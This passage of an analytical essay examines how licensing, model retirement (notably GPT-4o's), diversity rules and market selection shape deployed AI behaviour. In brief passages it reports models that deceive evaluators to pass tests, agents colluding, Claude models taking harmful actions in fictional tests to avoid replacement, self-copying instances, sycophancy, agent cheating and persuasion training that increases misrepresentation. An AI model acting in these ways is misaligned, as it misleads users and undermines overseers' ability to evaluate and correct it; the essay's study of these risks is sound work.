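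Karpf (2026) makes a different version of the charge from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay, published in September. He accepts that Amodei means what he says but objects that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the law to demand of others. He is especially doubtful about evaluators working inside the companies. Bank supervisors work similarly, but the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators paid much less than the staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that those the company pays well are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron.

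Amodei's November plan partly addresses this by proposing legal duties and an agency that can refuse approval. It doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators or where they would work afterwards. Amodei had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation draws accusations of regulatory capture. This accusation is hard to disprove because a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public. It is more useful to ask whether the rule would still look sensible if a competitor had proposed it. Compulsory testing by an agency that can block Anthropic's own models meets that standard fairly well.

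The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the president overreached in June by taking control of frontier releases in near-total secrecy and without clear authority from Congress. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking how it assesses models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's.

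The administration can reply that the order disclaims any licensing requirement and that the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants that power paired with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a narrower objection at the time. He said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked "the government picking the customers".

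These critics differ about how strict licensing should be, but on almost any view, secrecy is the weakest part of the American arrangement. A developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was based on safety. One good argument for keeping some of the test secret is that developers who know exactly what it contains may train their models to pass it.

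### What testing selects for

A licence that sets a maximum rate for some behaviour limits how far selection can raise the average. Suppose the authority licenses only assistants that praise weak work at most 25% of the time. The average then can't rise above 25%, however users move between licensed assistants, unless some assistant changes after its test. In the fleet of three, that rule would exclude C, which has a rate of 40%, and users switching between A and B couldn't raise the average above 20%.

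A licensing authority sees only how a system behaves in the test. Developers abandon or rework the systems that fail, and copy and build on the ones that pass. If this goes on for long enough, the test shapes the population of AI systems by selecting for whatever helps them pass.

In a mathematical model by Harris, selection favours deceiving human evaluators if deception increases a system's reproductive success, which for an AI system means the number of copies and successors it leaves. This can happen even if nobody wants deceptive systems. In practice, the outcome therefore depends on whether deceiving evaluators leads to more copies and successors.

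Suppose half of all designs are honest and pass review 60% of the time, while the other half mislead the reviewers and pass 80% of the time. Each design that passes leaves the same number of successors, which inherit its type. The ratio of misleading to honest designs then grows by a third every round. Misleading designs make up 81% of the population after five rounds and 95% after ten.

With the same numbers, if reviewers detected the deception more than a quarter of the time and refused those designs, misleading designs would pass less than 60% of the time and die out. A penalty after release could have the same effect if it reduced their successors by more than a quarter. Reviewers can also rely more on facts that are hard to fake. A program that checks whether a file is still there is harder to mislead than a person who rates how trustworthy an answer sounds.

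*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values* follows simulated populations of models through repeated rounds of testing. It assumes that each belief a model holds has a test score and a true value in use, which are correlated but not identical. Deceptive beliefs, which score well and do harm, could become established even when the correlation was high. Better evaluators helped most when the tests also changed over time. Because the populations are abstract, the results are better evidence that the problem can arise than of how common it is among real products.

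A simple calculation helps explain why a good test can fail in this way. Suppose candidates' test scores and true safety both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.8, and the authority licenses the top tenth by score. About 1.7% of the licensed systems will be less safe than the average candidate. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 16%.

A low failure rate, such as 1.7% of licensed systems, doesn't show how many people use the unsafe ones. If one of sixty licensed assistants is unsafe and also the cheapest, it might account for half of all conversations. The correlation between test results and safety is also likely to fall as developers learn what the test contains. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report almost every time, but this is little evidence that it would block techniques nobody has reported.

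### Testing agents one at a time

Most licensing proposals are designed for a single system in a laboratory, but many AI agents now work among other agents, buying from them, checking their code or answering their messages. *Emergence World* provides evidence that a system certified alone can behave differently among others. Testing an agent alone can't reveal behaviour that appears only in response to another agent.

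The collusion experiment by Han and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because their agents' behavior depended on how many had to take part for the scheme to benefit them. An agent tested alone would have had no one to collude with, and whether an agent passed a test in a group of eight might have depended on that threshold.

The authority could test systems together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each new licence. Ten licensed systems form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Testing a new system among the agents it is most likely to meet would be more practical. However, the result could become out of date if the popularity of other systems changed, even if the licensed system stayed the same.

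*Ecology of AI Agents* proposes that society should pace the introduction of agents by number as well as by type. An ordinary licence approves a type of agent and lets the developer run as many instances as it can sell. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a day and makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks. A thousand such agents make about one serious mistake a day, and a million make about a thousand. People can investigate one mistake a day and perhaps fix the cause before the next.

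Contacts between agents can grow faster than the number of agents. A thousand agents form about half a million possible pairs, and ten thousand form about fifty million. If problems arise from particular encounters, a tenfold increase in agents could cause up to a hundredfold increase in problems, although most agents will never meet. Releasing agents in stages would let an authority watch for this and stop at ten thousand if needed.

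Counting agents is awkward, however, because a developer can start a new instance in seconds, and one agent that works all day may do more than a hundred that each answer a single email. A limit on tasks or computing power would be harder to evade. It would also have to apply to every developer, or customers would switch to one without a limit. Downloadable models, which people run on their own machines, would largely escape it.

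### After the licence is granted

A licence reflects how the system behaved when it was tested, and the authority won't hear about later drift unless the rules count it as a change that must be reported. Expiry dates help only if the system changes slowly. A product updated every five hours, as Cursor's coding model was, would go through nearly 900 versions under a six-month licence. The authority would have to rely on the developer's own update reviews and inspect those rather than each version.

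The usual licence also has no terms covering share of use, so it applies equally to an assistant with a thousand users and one with a billion, provided that both passed. In the fleet of three assistants, C would never have broken its licence, because it raised the average only by growing from 20% of use to 25%.

A licence could limit market share. If C's licence had capped its share at 20% and the users who left A had gone to B instead, selection would have raised the average by 0.5 points rather than 1.5. The government briefly did something similar in June 2026, when it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 before anyone else because of cyber risks. Both limits restricted who had access but didn't set a market share. Any such limit requires someone to choose which customers go without, which is what Altman objected to.

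## Withdrawing models from use

A licence depends on tests done before release, but some flaws appear only after people have used a system for months. The developer can then withdraw it. In the Price equation, withdrawal sets a system's share of use to zero, as a refused licence does. By then, however, people may depend on the system and have to find a replacement. Governments occasionally force a withdrawal, as the US government did with Fable 5, but normally the developer decides, often for commercial reasons.

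### From announcement to deletion

People use "retirement" for several events. A developer first announces that it will withdraw a model, which the industry calls deprecation, and the model keeps working until the stated date. The developer may then remove the model from its own app but still let other companies use it through the API, the interface their software sends requests to. Later it ends API access as well. The weights can stay in storage after that, and the developer can bring the model back unless it deletes them. The table shows which of these steps GPT-4o has reached.

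| Step | What remains possible | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing retirement | Everything, until the stated date | 29 January 2026 for ChatGPT, 14 October 2026 for the last API versions |
| Ending access in the app | Use through other companies' software | 13 February 2026 for most users |
| Ending API access | Restoring the model from stored weights | Due on 14 January 2027 |
| Deleting the weights | Nothing, unless another copy exists | No announcement |

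OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster withdrawal. Preview models may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models, according to its *Model deprecations* page, down from six months in an older version. Its recent notices have been close to the minimum. On 23 November 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would end on 22 January. Cloud companies that offer the same models may set other dates. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026), standard GPT-4o deployments on Microsoft's cloud would end on 31 March 2026, six weeks after the model was removed from ChatGPT.

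In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept offering it to all paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic hasn't promised to keep other models available after retirement.

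### The retirement of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Most users lost access to GPT-4o that day. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Sam Altman restored the model for paying subscribers. He said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT-4o on February 13* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that he also assured users of ample notice.

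In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. In effect, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from some conversations.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now had better personalities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a petition that disputed the 0.1% figure because ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. That objection is fair only if the figure is supposed to show how many people wanted the model, rather than how many used it.

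OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice before withdrawing GPT-4o. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers still have some access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. On 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and the oldest dated version was due to be removed on 23 October. The last two dated versions will stop in January 2027, after three months' notice instead of the promised six. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice, and a developer complained about it on OpenAI's forum. GPT-4o could stay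 in limited use after the shutdown, because some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity.

### What users said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts that carried the hashtag during nine days in August 2025. Two researchers hand-coded every post; the posts came from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were more likely to mention users' rights (27.7%, against 14.9% of the others), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% mentioned rights.

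Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the way it replied, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to account for its decisions and 42% for access to GPT-4o. So far, Wu has checked only how GPT-4o mini sorted the reasons, and only on 200 posts. Both samples consist of people who joined a public campaign, so we can't infer from them what a typical GPT-4o user thought.

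Many campaigners said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations, each either about mental health or with an AI companion. A clinical psychologist wrote the ten user messages in each conversation. Each of three OpenAI models replied to every message five times, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

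| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy are small enough to be due to chance, but the other two differences are statistically clear. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger, but more willing to give advice that they should have left to a professional.

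Some individual conversations showed much larger gaps. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described distress, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. With a user who had panic attacks, GPT-4o did better on advice safety, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

The result on empathy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Scores close to 9 leave little room for one model to stand out, and the test didn't measure humour or flattery, which may be part of what people missed. The first author's company makes the scoring tool, and nobody has yet validated it against human experts. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, whereas most ChatGPT users had moved to GPT-5.2 by the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The GPT-4o in the test may also have differed from the one people loved, because OpenAI never issued a dated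 API version of its later updates. Still, the study suggests that vulnerable users both gained and lost something in the move to newer models.

### Why timing matters

Suppose a system has a share s of all use and shows some behaviour at a rate r. If its users move to systems with an average rate of r′, withdrawing it changes the overall average by

s × (r′ − r)

Rates lie between 0% and 100%, so the change can't be larger than the system's share of use, s. Removing a system with 0.1% of use can lower the average by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would happen only if that system always showed the behaviour and its replacements never did. If it flattered people 50% of the time and its replacements did so 20% of the time, the average would fall by 0.03 points.

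OpenAI's 0.1% is a share of ChatGPT's users, and people devoted to GPT-4o may have talked to it more than most. If each of them had ten times as many conversations as the average user, GPT-4o's share of conversations would have been about 1%, and removing it could have made a difference of at most about 1 percentage point.

OpenAI could affect the average far more by changing the default in August 2025 than by removing an optional model the following February. Before the August change, people got GPT-4o without choosing it. Afterwards, only paying subscribers could select it. Under the convention used for Grok 4.1, changing the default was a change within ChatGPT, while removing the optional model affected selection among systems.

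The imaginary fleet of three frozen assistants shows what happens if a regulator waits while a bad system grows. Withdrawing C, the flatterer, at the start lowers the average from 19% to 13.75% and forces a fifth of all use to move. Withdrawing it after ten rounds lowers the average much more, from 35.2% to 16.3%. But C then handles 80% of all use, so four times as much has to move, and people have already put up with ten rounds of rising flattery.

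Companies usually have reasons to wait until a model is unpopular before withdrawing it. Few customers will then complain, and the company stops paying to run a model that few people use. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number. Ordinary retirements therefore tend to come when they have the least effect on the average values of the AI population.

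### Traits that outlast a model

A trait can outlast the model that made it popular. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got changes to their personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's statement doesn't show that flattery came along with the warmth. But if GPT-4o's influence made the other models just 0.2 points more flattering, average flattery would rise despite GPT-4o's retirement.

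Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users also tried to rebuild GPT-4o by setting up their own versions through the API and using the original model to train them. A version that runs on a different model trained to imitate GPT-4o's replies will keep working after API access ends, unlike one that sends requests to GPT-4o.

Old conversations can also pass a withdrawn model's writing to its replacement. OpenAI kept people's chats with GPT-4o and assigned them to newer models, so when someone continues one, the new model receives GPT-4o's earlier replies as context. It is unclear how much this affects the new model's own replies.

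### How software leaves a retired model

When a model is retired, companies that build on it have to replace it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved a project off a model or service that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. Kim matched 3,933 changes to past shutdowns, and two people checked a sample so the results could account for false matches. An estimated 82% of genuine moves came after the shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days after it.

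The software may have worked for some of that time. The checkers classed 40% of the late moves as repairs and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure. Some projects may have had no active users. Other failures went unnoticed because the software hid them, as with a program for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Longer notice seems to help. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of moves were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice is associated with about 60% lower odds of a late move. Taken at face value, this means OpenAI's decision to give three months' notice for GPT-4o instead of six multiplies those odds by about 2.6. But the relationship is loose. An earlier OpenAI model had six months' notice, and 97% of moves were still late. The service with a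 year's notice also required developers to rewrite their code, which may have made them plan ahead.

These delays don't keep a retired model in use, because requests to it fail. Only 8% of the moves that named a new model went to a different company, and developers who stayed typically took the company's suggested successor. The company that withdraws a model therefore has a great deal of influence over the values of its replacement. Few customers seem to check those values, since only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned a suite of tests for the new model.

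### Weights that anyone can download

OpenAI can withdraw GPT-4o because the model runs only on computers that OpenAI and its partners control. The developer of a model with open weights can't withdraw it this way, because people who have the weights can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer. They can also make more copies, and nobody has a list of who has one.

The developer of an open model can still take the file off its own site and ask other sites to do the same. It can also stop offering a licence to new users, but a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets people who already have the file keep using and sharing it. A government could ban the model, which would probably stop most companies but not someone running it privately. People also alter open models and publish the results under new names, so a search for the original file would miss many of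 them.

Such measures can still reduce a model's share of use, because most people choose what is easy to get. If a takedown cut an open model's share from 5% to 0.5%, it would have about nine tenths of the effect on the population average that a complete withdrawal would have. It would work least well on people who want the model for its bad behaviour.

In July 2026 a coalition of GPT-4o campaigners, led by an Austrian digital rights group, asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings are little evidence of whether GPT-4o flatters people or misses a crisis, and once the weights were public OpenAI could never withdraw that version again. As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the weights. That request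 is much easier to grant, and it would let OpenAI either bring the model back or retire it permanently. 量子位 reported in October that OpenAI had not responded.

### The case against forced retirement

The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some people who lose a chatbot may grieve as they would for a friend. She also thinks that isolated or neurodivergent people can benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. The blogger Simon Willison pointed out in August 2025 that even making a chatbot more careful can hurt people who rely on it. He was writing about OpenAI's plan to stop ChatGPT giving direct answers to questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend. In *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, Anthropic now offers advice to people affected by such changes.

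Anthropic lists other drawbacks of retiring a model, including that researchers can no longer compare it with newer ones. In fictional tests, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took harmful actions to avoid it, so retiring a model could itself provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also says that retirement might matter to the models' own welfare, though it calls this the most speculative concern.

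On the other side, families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes the view of one critic, Terre, that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the danger, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its removal. Terre is right that affection for a model doesn't show that it is good for people, since users in testing also liked the sycophantic update of April 2025. But by this reasoning, any product that people fight to keep would look dangerous, and some of the posts in Lai's sample gave ordinary reasons for keeping the model, such as a business that depended on it.

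Forced retirement also swaps a system with known faults for one with unknown faults. By February 2026, the public had used GPT-4o for 21 months and knew a good deal about how it could go wrong. GPT-5.1, one of its successors, was withdrawn from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its launch. A fault that takes six months to notice might never be found in a model withdrawn that soon, and the next model could inherit it.

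The case for forcing people off a model is strongest when tests show that it does more harm than its replacement and many people still use it. By February 2026, GPT-4o no longer had many users, and Keeman and Keeman's mixed results gave only partial evidence that it did more harm than its replacement. OpenAI could have kept it for existing subscribers, closed it to new ones, and continued to send sensitive conversations to another model. This would have cost OpenAI some money and barely affected the average behaviour of AI in use, and it would have given the people who depended on GPT-4o more time to leave.

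## Diversity requirements and market structure

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, most users got a different assistant on the same day. A change can reach that many people at once only if they all depend on one system. Diversity requirements limit this dependence, and market structure affects how much of it arises. Both safeguards act on the whole mix of systems in use, whereas licences and withdrawals remove particular systems.

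### What diversity protects against

Spreading use across several assistants does little to reduce the average harm from bad updates, but it can make a failure that affects everyone much less likely. Suppose every assistant has a 10% chance each year of a bad update that raises its rate of flattery by 40 percentage points. The expected rise across all use is 4 points whether one assistant handles everything or four assistants, whose bad updates are independent, each handle a quarter. But the chance that everybody gets a bad update falls from 10% with one assistant to 0.01% with four, while the chance that at least some people get one rises from 10% to 34%. Partial failures are easier to deal with because people can switch to an assistant that still works, and testers can compare the faulty one with it.

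The protection gained from using several AI systems depends on their failures being independent. Suppose three AI systems check every prescription in a hospital, and each misses 5% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same prescription in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of cases, or one in 8,000. But suppose the three share a flaw, perhaps because their training data left out a new drug, and this flaw makes them all miss the same 2% of dangerous prescriptions. Each system still misses 5% in total, so testing them one at a time would show the same error rate as before. Yet all three fail together in about 2% of cases, or one in 50. Adding a fourth system with the same flaw would hardly lower that rate.

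Three products that share a flaw are therefore close to a monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the mistakes coincide.

The simplest diversity requirement would make a hospital or ministry buy from more than one supplier. An inspector can check that easily, but two suppliers may have built their products on the same base model, the general-purpose model that a company adapts for a particular use. A stricter rule could require different base models, which would force suppliers to disclose what they build on. A regulator could also cap any one system's share of use, without needing to know how the systems work.

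Caps raise the average cheating rate when the most popular system is also the one that cheats least. According to Gray Swan's figures, a cap that moved a fifth of all agent tasks from GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8% cheating) to Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) would raise the average by 1.4 percentage points. The regulator would be accepting that increase in return for protection against a bad update to Astra.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

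Engineers relied on this kind of diversity long before language models. In multi-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

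In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

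At least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, about 126 such tests would have been expected, given how often each program failed. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults Knight and Leveson had found so far all appeared at both universities, which suggests that they didn't come from habits students had picked up at one university. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

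Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI instead of the students. The original specification was given to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

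Even so, voting helped a good deal. A single program failed 387 times per million on average, while a group of three using majority vote failed 131 times. About two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. Imperfect diversity is therefore still worth having, at least when a question has a right answer and the wrong answers differ. It would help much less with flattery, because if two of three assistants tend to praise weak work, they will outvote the honest one.

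### How alike language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing | Extra agreement if one company made both |
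|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% | 2 points |
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% | 7 points |

Models from different companies make nearly as many of the same mistakes as models from one company, so a rule that only requires a second supplier would achieve little. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even across companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

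Models that make similar mistakes are also less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which employers ranked real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is harmless, because some applicants were a poor fit and any sensible employer would have rejected them. Kim and colleagues also mention Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more of them to choose from.

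Other measurements give similar results. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wenger and Kenett that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other far more than people's do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes are now known, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than they seem, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

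*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a broader objection to such measurements. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their successes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. But suppose both models always get the easier half of the questions right and each has a 60% chance on every question in the other half. They would then both be right or both be wrong on 76% of questions, even though their successes are independent on each question. An analyst who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra 8 percentage points for monoculture.

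When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, most of the apparent monoculture on the same two leaderboards shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions in a blind spot that all the models share look hard. This makes monoculture hardest to measure where it is greatest. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies.

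When all three systems miss a dangerous prescription, the hospital's remedy depends on the cause, though the danger to the patient is the same either way. If the systems share a gap in their training data, a supplier with different data would help, but if the case is just very hard, the hospital needs a pharmacist.

### Variation gives selection something to work on

Diversity also has a drawback unrelated to correlated errors. Selection can move the average only if systems differ. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes variation as the fuel for natural selection, and every new model adds to it.

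The size of the effect is easy to work out. If total use stays constant, the covariance term in the Price equation equals

b × Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the flattery rates, weighted by share of use, and b is how much faster a system grows for each extra point of flattery. In the fleet of three assistants the variance is 129 and selection added 1.5 points, so b is about 0.012. Each extra point of flattery went with about 1.2% more growth.

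If the three assistants' rates had been half as far from the average, at 14.5%, 19.5% and 29.5%, the variance would be a quarter as large, and with the same b, selection would add only 0.4 points. If the assistants were identical, selection would add nothing, but all three would share any flaw.

The sign of b depends on what customers choose. If customers disliked flattery as much as these customers liked it, the same variety would lower the average by 1.5 points. Variety speeds up selection in either direction, so a regulator who wants more variety should first find out what customers prefer.

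The two aims are partly compatible, because a regulator can require variety in one respect and uniformity in another. For example, it could require base models to be trained on different data, which makes shared blind spots less likely, while holding every product to the same maximum rate of flattery. However, it would have to specify which behaviours should be uniform, so it couldn't cover flaws that haven't been discovered.

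### Breeders, ecosystems and markets

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on AI systems that can evolve. In the abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide which systems reproduce and by what criteria, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread in an open environment without anyone's permission, and human control erodes. The researchers say that in ecosystems selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that announced the study, they want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control.

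The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles domestication, and that the more people direct selection with foresight, the less reason there is to expect selfish traits. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes feral AI as further off than the trio suggest. Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

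That last claim is too strong for commercial products. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached everyone partly because users in the trial seemed to like it. Even if it has no goals, a model that misleads customers in ways they enjoy can gain users, and its developer may build the next model on it.

Boudry could answer that this is still breeding, since people make all the choices, but breeders don't always get what they want. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. In their answer to Boudry, Müller and his co-authors make the related point that people will have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour because nobody will understand what is happening inside. Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia.

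The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since both think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing agents that can copy themselves. Neither scenario quite describes today's market. Companies control which models exist, as breeders do, but millions of customers decide which ones become widely used. Each customer chooses for their own reasons, and none of them chooses the average behaviour that results.

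*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models mathematically what human choices can achieve in such a population. An aligned AI instance spends some of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself, so self-directed instances multiply faster in normal times. But instances that share weights and computers can all fail together, and people can then choose which ones to restore.

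Suppose self-directed instances grow by 20% in nine rounds out of ten, but a failure in the tenth wipes out 90% of them. Over ten rounds they shrink to about half their original number. Aligned instances grow by only 10% in the good rounds but lose only 10% in the bad one, because people restore them, so they roughly double. If the self-directed instances learn to restore themselves and lose only 20% in the bad round, they roughly quadruple, and being helpful is no longer an advantage.

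Lo and Zhao find the same dependence in their model, where selection favours alignment only if people can tell which systems helped them and the systems still need people's help to recover. They also find that alignment established through restrictions can erode once the restrictions end. The model is very abstract, and its instances compete to copy themselves, unlike commercial chatbots. Its most useful lesson for market structure is that customers can reward good behaviour only if they can recognise it.

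### When competition changes the competitors

Companies change their products to win customers, so competition can change individual AI systems as well as determine which ones customers choose. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who picked which of two messages they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. The table shows the results of a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made the model no more persuasive.

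| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained self | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections (disinformation) | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections (disinformation) | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media (disinformation) | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
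| Social media (disinformation) | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Harmful behavior became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons across both kinds of training and five kinds of harm, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

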